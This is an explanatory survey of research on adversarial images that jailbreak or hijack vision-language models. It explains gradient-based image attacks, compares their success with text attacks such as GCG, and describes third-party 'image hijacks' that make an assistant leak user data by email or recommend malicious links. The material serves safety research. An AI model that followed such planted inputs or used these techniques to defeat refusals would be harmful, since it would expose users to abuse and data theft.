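# Why continuous image inputs make vision-language model alignment harder to secure

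## How images enter a language model, and the argument that they weaken its safety

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can photograph a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped, or paste in a chart and ask for the trend. Most large commercial chat assistants are now VLMs.

In 2023 three groups of researchers argued that image input brings an old security problem into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend. The problem is that small, calculated changes to a picture can make a neural network misread it. Researchers have known this since 2013 and have no general remedy. The three papers are *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* by Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues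 (2023), and *Image Hijacks* by Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), which first circulated in 2023.

### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM consists of an image encoder, a connector (or "projector") and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model that is about the simplest example. All three groups attacked some version of LLaVA.

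The picture starts as a grid of numbers, three colour values for each pixel, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. LLaVA's encoder, a network called CLIP, turns this grid X into a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that summarise what the different regions of the picture contain. Call the result Z = g(X). The connector is a single matrix W, and multiplying by it gives H = W·Z. The vectors in H have the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words, so they can sit in one sequence with the user's question. The model then writes its answer one piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on everything before it, the picture included:

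p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Liu and colleagues first trained W with the encoder and the language model frozen, so that W would produce image vectors the language model could use. Then they trained W and the language model together.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's open model Gemma 3 reduces an image of 896 × 896 pixels (about 2.4 million colour values) to 256 vectors. It cuts the image into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches to get the 256 vectors and passes those through a linear connector.

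Other designs vary the pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a small two-layer network as its connector. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also adds image features directly to the first three layers of the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the early-to-middle layers of Google's Gemma 4 12B themselves behave like an image encoder. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture.

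Text takes a narrower road. The model first splits a typed sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up one stored vector, an embedding, for each. Someone who can only type can therefore only choose from that list, and no token lies a hair's breadth from "cat". Image vectors come from no list. In Qwen2.5-VL, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, they go into the language model's context just as word embeddings do, but their values can be whatever the encoder and connector produce, and a slight change to a pixel generally shifts them slightly. (The literature often calls them "visual tokens" all the same.)

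Some vision-language models give the language model discrete image tokens instead of continuous inputs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) converts each picture into discrete codes and adds those codes to the text vocabulary, so a 512 × 512 picture becomes 1,024 tokens. The pixels are as fine-grained as in any other model, but each image token the language model receives comes from a finite list.

### Safety training

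A language model is first trained to continue text from the internet, and after this stage it may continue a harmful request as fluently as a harmless one. Developers then apply safety training, most commonly by two methods when Qi and colleagues wrote. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. After safety training, the model will usually refuse to explain how to get away with murder. However, training has only made this refusal more probable, and its probability still depends on the whole input. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it learned to refuse.

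### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked with image classifiers, networks that assign one label to each picture. A good classifier ought to ignore a change too small for a person to notice, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the label. For a picture x with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they sought the change r that solves

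minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, ‖r‖₂ is the length of r as a vector, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss, which falls as the network comes closer to giving the label l.

They found such changes for every picture they tried. Their best-known examples come from AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time. They paired pictures it had labelled correctly with altered copies that look the same to a person but that AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen examples was 0.0065. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel, as it is elsewhere in the paper, it is less than two of the 255 steps a colour value can take.

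Random changes do far less damage than calculated ones, so small size alone does not explain the effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, a classifier still labeled about half correctly. Calculated changes with roughly a sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero.

The same changes also fooled other networks, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digit images into halves and trained separate networks on each. Pictures altered to fool one network caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they made the alterations roughly two-thirds larger, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of matching size. Transfer matters for security because an attacker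 who cannot inspect the target network may be able to prepare the picture on a different one.

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial pictures might be so rare that ordinary testing never includes one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to almost any picture. Goodfellow and colleagues soon proposed a simpler explanation, that the tiny effects of changes to many pixels add up.

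### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case against image inputs runs as follows.

1. Image inputs are nearly continuous and high-dimensional.
2. Adversarial examples are therefore easy to find among them.
3. A decade of research has not removed adversarial examples.
4. The image reaches the same language model whose answers safety training is supposed to govern.

Conclusion: adding image input to a language model weakens its alignment in the worst case.

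Qi and colleagues assert all four claims, and only they rest the first premise on both properties. Carlini and colleagues and Bailey and colleagues cite continuity alone. Images are only "nearly" continuous because each colour value moves in small steps between 256 settings. Qi and colleagues illustrate the contrast with text using *MiniGPT-4* (2023), the open model they mainly tested. A 224 × 224 colour picture takes up 32 places in its input and can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different forms, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10¹²⁸ combinations. Even 10¹²⁸ is far too many to search exhaustively, so the difference in size is limited evidence that images are easier to attack. An attacker needs a way to tell which small changes would help, and continuity makes that easier.

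The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and the authors differ in how confident they are in it. Carlini and colleagues write that a continuous input makes adversarial examples "orders of magnitude simpler to create", because the attacker no longer has to search among discrete tokens. Qi and colleagues call the greater ease of image attacks an empirical intuition that no theory guarantees, and add that better methods of searching through text could narrow the gap. All three groups supported the premise with experiments in which images overcame the safeguards of open models.

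On the third premise, Qi and colleagues state that defence against visual adversarial examples remains an open problem. Bailey and colleagues agree, citing a public benchmark on which robustness had improved only slowly. Carlini and colleagues use the past decade of research on adversarial examples mainly to show that such inputs almost always exist. They don't settle whether lessons from older defences will apply to language models.

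The fourth premise follows from the pipeline, and every group relies on it. The clearest example is MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to Vicuna, an existing chat model, through one linear layer and leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged. Vicuna learned to refuse from text conversations collected from ChatGPT, and the weights that produce those refusals also process the image vectors. The consequences of an attack are therefore more serious than in 2013, because a fooled VLM can write anything a language model can, not just give a wrong label as a classifier would.

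To judge whether the conclusion follows, it helps to separate two measures of alignment. Let harm(x) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to input x. Typical-case alignment concerns the average of harm(x) over the inputs people ordinarily send, while worst-case alignment concerns its maximum over every input the model accepts. MiniGPT-4 without a picture is identical to Vicuna, so every attack that works on Vicuna still works, and allowing pictures can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. This follows almost entirely from logic, but whether an increase matters in practice depends on the second premise, that attackers can find pictures that elicit harmful answers with less effort than text that does the same.

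Carlini and colleagues conjecture that stronger text attacks would also make text-only models misbehave. If they are right, a successful image attack exposes a weakness the language model already had, and the image is mostly a convenient way to reach it. Qi and colleagues instead see the image input itself as the weakness, and think each new kind of input needs its own defences.

### What the authors wanted to know, and what they concluded

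Carlini and colleagues tested whether models stay aligned on inputs optimised to break them, a property they call adversarial alignment. They turned to images because the text attacks then available were too weak to settle the question. They concluded that safety-trained models may be "usually harmless" without being harmless under attack. Testing a model on ordinary prompts can support the claim that it is usually harmless, but doesn't show how it behaves under attack.

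Some alignment researchers believe that sufficiently advanced models could pose an existential risk. If so, Carlini and colleagues write, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once "would be devastating". Average behaviour is therefore the wrong measure of that risk. The harms in the paper's own experiments were mild: abusive language, and poor advice on getting away with murder. Carlini and colleagues also thought that training methods which ignore optimised inputs were unlikely to eliminate even the practical security risks of existing models.

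Qi and colleagues studied the security risks of the move towards models with several kinds of input, and looked for a single image that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They ended by asking how the field can achieve alignment in a hostile environment while adversarial examples remain unsolved. They also cautioned policymakers against writing RLHF into regulation as the standard safety method. In the conference version of the paper, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) add that OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests, added mitigations, and cited their work in the safety documentation for GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input.

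Bailey and colleagues asked how much control an image could exert over a model, and jailbreaking was only one of their four tests. They call an adversarial image that controls a VLM while it runs an "image hijack". They had in mind a personal assistant that reads email, browses the web, makes purchases and runs code for its user. Such an assistant acts by writing text that other software carries out, so an attacker who controls that text can also control what the assistant does.

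### Two kinds of attacker

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the user attacks the model, typically with a jailbreak. This attacker chooses the entire input and doesn't need to hide anything, so the picture can look like coloured static. If the model is openly published, the attacker also has its weights, which researchers call white-box access, and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the answer. Qi and colleagues point out that one person could make a widely effective image and post it online for anyone to use, so attackers may not need technical skill for long.

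In the other situation, a third party attacks an honest user, who asks the assistant to summarise a web page containing a picture the attacker has prepared. This attacker works under tighter limits. The picture may have to pass for an ordinary one, may fill only part of the screen the assistant reads, and must work whatever the user types. Bailey and colleagues tested versions of all three limits.

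A jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal, but a third party may want something the model never learned to refuse. In two of Bailey and colleagues' tests, the image had to make the model recommend a link or write a command to send an email. Both actions are harmless in most conversations, but they cause damage when the link leads to malware or the email sends the user's private data to the attacker. A model trained to refuse every harmful request would therefore resist jailbreaks but could still be vulnerable to these third-party attacks.

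## Why continuity and high dimension make harmful inputs easier to find

The second premise, that adversarial examples are easy to find among images, rests on images being both nearly continuous and high-dimensional. Continuity lets an attacker calculate which way to change the input. Dimension is the number of separate values in the input, and so the number the attacker can change. The two properties usually appear together, but an input can have one without the other. A thermostat dial is continuous but has only one value to adjust, while a 500-page document is discrete but contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

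### What continuity gives an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants a particular answer from a model whose weights are public. Let L(x) be the loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer to picture x. The gradient of L, written ∇L(x), is a list with one entry for each colour value, and each entry is the rate at which L changes as that value changes. For a small change δ,

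L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

so the attacker can lower the loss by moving every colour value against its entry in the gradient, then recalculating and repeating. A standard procedure called backpropagation works out all the entries in one backward pass through the network, for a few times the cost of running the model once. Testing the values one at a time would take 150,528 runs for a 224 × 224 colour picture.

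The gaps between the 256 levels of a colour value matter little in practice. The model converts the levels to real numbers before its first layer, and its calculations work equally well for values between levels, so the gradient exists. The attacker can calculate with fractions and round at the end, which moves no value by more than 1/510 of its range. "Continuous" here means only that one level is a small enough step for the approximation above to remain useful. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that shifting each colour value of a photograph by about one level, in the direction given by a single gradient calculation, was enough to change the label it received from GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

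An attacker can compute gradients for text too, since the model turns each token into a vector of real numbers. But following the gradient usually leads to a point between tokens. The attacker has to move to an actual token, often far away, where the gradient's approximation may no longer hold. The attacker can therefore use the gradient only to pick candidates, and must run the model to check them. Qi and colleagues ran image and text searches for the same number of steps and found that the text search took roughly 12 times as much computation.

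*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025) provides some more recent support for the idea that continuity matters inside a VLM. It analyses a toy language model with a single attention layer and predicts that, near any given input, the image influences the output more than the text does. In the accompanying experiment, as predicted, small image changes shifted the model's output probabilities more than swapping words for synonyms did. However, someone typing a jailbreak isn't limited to synonyms, so this result applies only to small changes and doesn't show which channel is weaker when the attacker can enter anything.

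### How tiny changes add up

A gradient tells the attacker which way to move, but it doesn't explain why moving each pixel by an invisible amount should achieve anything. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation starts with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the input, w the list of weights and η the attacker's change, the output becomes

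w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To push the output up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every term in w·η is positive. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The budget ε limits each input separately and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, while the shift grows with n. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. If ε is one level, or 1/255 of the range, the shift is about 590 × m.

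Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison. If each value moves up or down by ε at random, the terms mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, the sum is typically around εm√n, or about 1.5m, which is 388 times smaller than the calculated change. This explains why the noise in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments had so little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried noise as a defence. An ordinary digit classifier misread 89.4% of images altered along the gradient. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits did about as badly, misreading 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the type of noise.

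Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be attacked as if they were. Designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. The main evidence for this argument was that attacks succeeded with only one gradient calculation.

### Does a bigger picture make a weaker model?

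The figure of 590m is based on the assumption that m stays the same as n grows, which is usually not true in real networks. Developers normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, so that its output stays at a manageable size. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the shift εmn grows only as √n. The advantage over random noise stays the same, because the effect of the noise shrinks by the same factor.

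Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, made this correction and proved √n growth for a wide class of networks before training, almost regardless of their design. To check whether the growth survives training, they enlarged small photographs, 32 pixels on each side, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same, but the networks' total sensitivity to pixel changes grew in line with √n. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies n by 64, so sensitivity should rise about eightfold. The pattern also held when they started with detailed pictures and shrank them.

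Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by then. The proofs also don't cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The image encoders in most VLMs have these connections, so applying the √n rule to them is an extrapolation.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument from dimension. They point out that the attacker's shift w·η and the ordinary output w·x both grow with n, and that the ratio between them is what matters. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. The larger pictures have over 50 times as many inputs, yet both classifiers made errors on 2.7% of ordinary digits, and the changes needed to fool them looked equally large to a person.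 They also built a case with no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture was noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to use only the right half, so changing its answer required repainting that half.

Both groups enlarged pictures, but only one saw vulnerability rise, because the sensitivity to each pixel fell at different rates as pixels were added. In Tanay and Griffin's digit test, it fell about as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of pixels, and a 1/n decline exactly offsets the extra inputs. In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained, it fell only as fast as 1/√n, which is too slow to offset them. High dimension therefore does not make a classifier more vulnerable by itself, but it does when the sensitivity to each pixel falls more slowly than 1/n, as tends to happen in deep networks with ordinary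 training.

Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples geometrically. Real pictures fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes on that sheet, but the training data doesn't constrain it elsewhere, so the boundary can tilt until it lies almost flat against the sheet. A tiny step off the sheet then crosses it. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a version of this for linear classifiers. An adversarial example exists whenever an input lies further from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary, and a large angle between the two boundaries makes one possible even when this condition isn't met. They also construct a classifier that labels every real input correctly although each one has an adversarial example nearby, which shows that perfect test accuracy doesn't protect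 against such attacks.

A different objection concerns the claim that networks are nearly linear. Many networks are exactly linear within each small region of the input space but change slope at the borders between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced a method for finding every border along a straight line between two pictures. The line from a picture to its adversarial copy crossed many regions, whereas it would stay within one if the linear explanation held literally. It also typically crossed more regions than a line of equal length in a random direction (the median ratio was 1.36 in one set of tests). On average, the gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, whereas the idea that networks are vulnerable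 because they are too linear would suggest the opposite.

This is strong evidence against the linear account as a full explanation of why adversarial examples exist. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they are easy to find, because an attacker who recalculates the gradient after each small step doesn't need the network to be linear over the whole distance. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable their networks were, at least to invisible changes.

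For security, it may be more useful to ask what happens when the attacker controls only part of a picture. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) kept the picture size at 150,528 values and let the attacker change a randomly chosen share of them. Success depended almost entirely on the budget ε multiplied by the share controlled, as the linear model predicts, so an attacker with a tenth of the values needs about ten times the budget. Success dropped substantially only when the share fell below about 10%. This is bad news for an assistant that reads web pages, where a hostile picture may fill a modest part of the screen, although values scattered at random are not the same as a single patch.

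Newer theory has not settled the underlying cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) concludes from tests on many image sizes and network designs that high input dimension is a fundamental factor, but leaves open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or from how networks are built. It also argues that forcing a specific wrong label takes only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label. If something similar holds for VLMs, attackers could get a particular answer with little extra distortion.

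*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes vulnerability to how networks represent features internally. Networks often represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one feature through another. In an image model with internal vectors of 384 numbers, a common training technique left far fewer dimensions in effective use, and the predicted interference appeared as the number of effective dimensions fell. On this account, too few internal dimensions cause vulnerability, which is compatible with too many input dimensions making it worse. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) shows that even for linear classifiers, whether extra parameters help or hurt depends on the conditions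 and on how one measures vulnerability.

### Counting control in bits

Qi and colleagues' counts of possible images and texts can be compared by converting both to bits. The image has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. The 32 tokens of text hold about 425 bits, since choosing one of 10,000 tokens takes roughly 13.3 bits. The image therefore gives the attacker about 2,800 times as many bits to adjust.

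That ratio overstates the practical difference. A person can type more than 32 tokens, and a text of about 90,600 tokens would have as many possible versions as the picture. The encoder also turns many different pictures into nearly the same vectors, so some of the 1.2 million bits are useless to an attacker.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured what an attacker can do with each bit in text-only language models. He compared two attackers trying to make a model produce an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. One can replace tokens at the start of the input, while the other can directly alter the vectors that the model derives from those tokens, much as an image places vectors in a VLM's input without going through the vocabulary.

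The second attacker is far stronger. The number of output tokens that Fort could dictate grew in proportion to the number of positions he controlled:

t = κa

Here a is the number of positions whose vectors the attacker alters, t is the longest sequence the attacker can force about half the time, and κ is a constant for each model. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, κ was about 24, so altering one vector could force the next 24 tokens. With ordinary tokens, the attacker needed to change about eight positions to force a single output token. Altering vectors therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens per position.

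A vector also holds much more information than a token. In this model it consists of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, which makes 8,192 bits and 2⁸¹⁹² possible values. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸.) A token from the model's vocabulary of 50,304 carries about 15.6 bits. To allow for this, Fort divided the bits the attacker controls by the bits of output they determine:

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

where d is the number of entries in the vector, p the bits per entry and V the size of the vocabulary. Across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed between about 15 and 25 bits of input for each bit of output. Other models ranged more widely, up to 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. For token attacks on Pythia-70M the figure was 8.3, against 21.7 for vector attacks on the same model. Bit for bit, then, tokens were somewhat more effective.

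This suggests that text and images differ only in how much control they give an attacker. Fort likewise describes turning input into tokens as a powerful defence because it shrinks the space the attacker can use. Carlini and colleagues' conjecture that stronger text attacks would also break text-only models is consistent with this view.

The evidence is weaker than the formula suggests. Fort compared the two attacks on only one model, the smallest Pythia. His attacker could set vectors to any value, whereas someone attacking a VLM can only use vectors that an image can produce. Forcing a model to output a random string is also a different task from overcoming a refusal. And two attacks with equal power per bit can still take different amounts of effort. Fort's token search tried every token in the vocabulary at each of eight positions, about 400,000 trials, while the attack on vectors could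 follow a gradient.

### When the image becomes tokens too

Ordinary VLMs can't be used to determine whether continuity or high dimension matters more, because their image inputs have both. Models that convert images into discrete tokens come closer to separating the two. The attacker can still influence many positions, but the conversion to tokens breaks the chain of calculations that yields a gradient.

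In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested Chameleon, an open model from Meta that turns each picture into 1,024 tokens. They replaced the conversion step with a smooth approximation so that they could estimate a gradient, and prepared a separate picture for each of 80 harmful requests. With the approximation in place, the better version of their attack obtained harmful answers to 71.3% of the requests, compared with 63.8% for a leading text attack and 2.5% for the requests alone. The image attack succeeded on only six more requests than the text attack, but it needed roughly a third as much computation.

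A real user's image, however, would pass through the actual tokeniser. When Rando and colleagues restored it, the image attack's success rate fell from 71.3% to 47.5% with one approximation and from 70.0% to zero with the other. Both results are below the 63.8% for the text attack, which never relied on an approximation. The image attacker could still influence 1,024 tokens, compared with 20 added tokens in the text attack, so a larger input alone did not make images easier to attack than text. Images were easier to attack only when the attacker's gradient came from the same model being attacked. A closer approximation might recover some of that advantage, and the better of the two tested still overcame the model's refusals on nearly half the requests.

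## Whether images defeat safety training more easily than text does

The most direct test of the second premise is to attack nearly the same language model through images and through text, then compare how often each attack succeeds. All three 2023 papers report this comparison for ordinary VLMs, whose image inputs give an attacker a usable gradient, and in all three the best image attacks succeeded more often than the best text attacks. The size of the gap depended on how good the text search was and on what the attacker wanted the model to write.

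### The first comparisons

Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories and gave them to MiniGPT-4 with either a prepared picture or 32 prepared text tokens, the same input length as a picture. The same picture or text had to work for every instruction. Some pictures started as a photograph of a panda and could differ from it by at most ε, while the "unconstrained" picture could look like anything. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged by hand whether each answer complied. The table gives the percentage that complied.

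| Category | No attack | Image, ε = 16/255 | Image, unconstrained | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attacks | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The unconstrained image was more effective than text in every category, although the text search used far more computation. Text did better than the most tightly constrained image on disinformation and nearly as well on identity attacks. In a larger automated test with 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, text and the most tightly constrained image were almost equally effective. The share of toxic outputs rose from 34.8% without an attack to 54.8% with text, 53.6% with the most tightly constrained image and 66.0% with the unconstrained one.

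The text attack seems to have been faulty, since it halved the rate at which MiniGPT-4 complied with violence requests. The 60-point gap in that row therefore reflects a failed search more than the model's resistance to text. MiniGPT-4 also complied with about half of the disinformation and violence requests without any attack, so its safety training was weak to begin with. Both problems justify Qi and colleagues' caution about the comparison.

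Carlini and colleagues set a narrower task. After a harmless conversation, the attacker had to make the model produce a particular abusive phrase of one to three tokens. They tried two existing text-search methods, ARCA and GBDA, letting the attacker control up to 30 tokens. ARCA succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but in at most 8% on Vicuna. GBDA never got above 1% on Vicuna. Image attacks succeeded in 100% of cases on every VLM tested: LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter.

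The attacks needed only small changes to the random starting images. LLaVA was the easiest to attack, requiring on average a fifth to a third as much change as the other models. All of these systems feed images to a language model in broadly similar ways, so details of the design evidently affect how easy the attack is.

### How much of the gap was weak search

Vicuna's low score could mean that it resists hostile text, or that the search methods overlook texts that would work. Carlini and colleagues designed a control test to find out which. They needed cases where a working text was known to exist, so they first found such texts by brute force.

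They took short passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. For example, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if the preceding text is "The first name [", it may close the bracket instead. The researchers used such rare continuations, with a probability of about one in a million, as the test's targets. They already knew at least one text that produced each target, so a good search method should find that text or another that works.

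ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these methods missed most of the known solutions on a model without safety training, they can't show that Vicuna is safe, and the gap between 8% and 100% was partly due to weak search.

However, the control test doesn't prove that harmful texts exist for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues argued that they probably do, because the images had produced vectors at the language model's input that led to harmful output. This evidence is suggestive, but those vectors may not resemble any sequence of real tokens, so the claim about stronger text attacks remained a conjecture.

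About a month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) bore out the conjecture with a stronger text search called GCG. (Carlini and Nasr co-wrote both papers.) With a separate prompt for each target, GCG made Vicuna output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases and Llama-2-Chat, a model with stronger safety training, in 57%. GBDA, one of the two methods in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, scored 0% on both. GCG also found single texts that worked on many requests. On 100 requests not used in the search, one text succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, and another succeeded 84% of the time on Llama-2-Chat.

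For the text side of their comparison, Qi and colleagues used a search method called AutoPrompt, which Zou and colleagues also tested. AutoPrompt was much worse than GCG at forcing exact strings from Vicuna (25%), but it did equally well at getting Vicuna to comply with new requests (98%). AutoPrompt could therefore jailbreak a version of Vicuna, so the poor text results on MiniGPT-4 probably had as much to do with the goal Qi and colleagues gave the search as with the search itself.

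Text search has improved since 2023 but is still less dependable than image search. *Position* (2025), an essay on research into attacks against language models, describes gradient-based methods as less effective on text, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed humans. Many successful text attacks resemble social engineering, such as giving the model a persona or spreading a request over several turns. *TROPT* (2026) brings GCG and its successors together in one open framework, as earlier software libraries did for image attacks. It notes that defenders also use these methods, for example to audit models for safety.

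Comparing optimised images with optimised text leaves out some of the best text attacks, which people write by hand. The comparison may show which channel is easier to search automatically, but text could still be a model's weakest channel.

### Complying with a request and repeating a sentence

Bailey and colleagues had the strongest text baseline of the three papers because they used GCG. They attacked a version of LLaVA containing Llama-2-13B-Chat and gave the text attack 32 tokens, which they say is how many an image takes up in that model. Their results varied greatly between tests.

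In jailbreak tests, adversarial images with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 succeeded on 92 of 100 harmful requests, and adversarial text succeeded on 82. That difference is only slightly larger than chance would plausibly produce. Text succeeded more often than the images with the smallest budgets, which succeeded on no more than 10% of requests. An ordinary picture of the Eiffel Tower succeeded on four of the 100 requests.

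More surprisingly, text also beat the unconstrained images, which succeeded on only 64%. An unconstrained search can reach every image that a constrained search can, so better images were available and the search failed to find them. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the images were overfitted to the opening words used in training, so the model produced those words but then didn't answer the request. If so, 64% is a poor estimate of what an unconstrained attacker could achieve.

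The gap was far wider when the model had to write an exact sentence whatever the user asked. Image attacks succeeded 94% of the time at ε = 4/255 and 100% at ε = 32/255, compared with 13.5% for text attacks. In another test, the model had to copy the user's message into a correctly formatted email command. Image attacks succeeded in 96% of cases at ε = 32/255 and in every case without a constraint, while text attacks never succeeded.

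The 13.5% figure understates how well the text attack worked. Most of its outputs contained the target sentence but then added other words, which the strict scoring counted as failure. Such an output might be enough for an attacker who only wants a malicious link to appear on the screen. An email command leaves less room for error because other software has to parse it, and the text attack often produced pieces of the command without filling it in properly.

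Zou and colleagues' 57% for exact strings on Llama-2-Chat does not necessarily contradict these figures, because their task was easier. Their attacker wrote the whole user message and prepared a new one for each string, whereas Bailey and colleagues' attacker had to prepare a single text that would work alongside 1,000 instructions it had not been optimised on. Text attacks can therefore make a safety-trained model produce exact words, but this is harder when someone else writes the instructions.

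The experiments suggest that images help attackers most, compared with text, when the attack needs precise control over the output. Carlini and colleagues' gap between 100% success with images and 8% with text also came from a task that demanded particular words, although weak text search explains part of that gap. A jailbreak needs less precision because many different answers count as compliance, and with a good text search the gap shrank to ten points. This fits Fort's finding that an attacker needs a certain number of input bits to control each bit of output, since an image offers far more bits than a short text.

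Images are therefore a bigger problem for assistants that act on a user's behalf than for chatbots that only need to refuse harmful requests. Even there, an attacker who can get ordinary text to the model may do better with a typed instruction than with an optimised image. In their fourth test, Bailey and colleagues tried to make the model answer as though the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. A plain typed instruction worked on all 20 test questions, an unconstrained image on 85% of them, and an image with ε = 8/255 on only 5%.

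### Whether the images work on other models

All the image results so far come from attackers who had the model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so an outsider has to prepare the attack on an open model and hope that it transfers.

Text attacks developed on open models can also work on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues developed several such texts and counted a request as successful if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to Google's PaLM 2 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2. They acknowledge that the GPT-3.5 figure may be high partly because Vicuna, one of the open models they used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

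Image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 open VLMs with different image encoders, language models and training data. An attacker with a model's weights could always optimise an image to jailbreak that model, and the search took about as long whether or not its language model had been through safety training.

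The same images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised single images against eight VLMs at once, which took about as many steps as optimising against one. These images jailbroke all eight but still failed on every VLM outside the group.

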